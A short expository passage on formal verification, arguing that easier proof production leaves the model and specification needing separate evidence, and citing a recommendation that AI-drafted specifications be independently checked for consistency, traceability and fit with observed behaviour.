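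Making proofs easier to produce therefore reduces the part of the error budget that proofs already covered, while the model and the specification still need separate evidence. AI can help draft both, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends independently checking every AI-written specification, including whether it is consistent, traces back to the system's requirements and fits observed behaviour. Checking a specification against observed behaviour is a form of testing.
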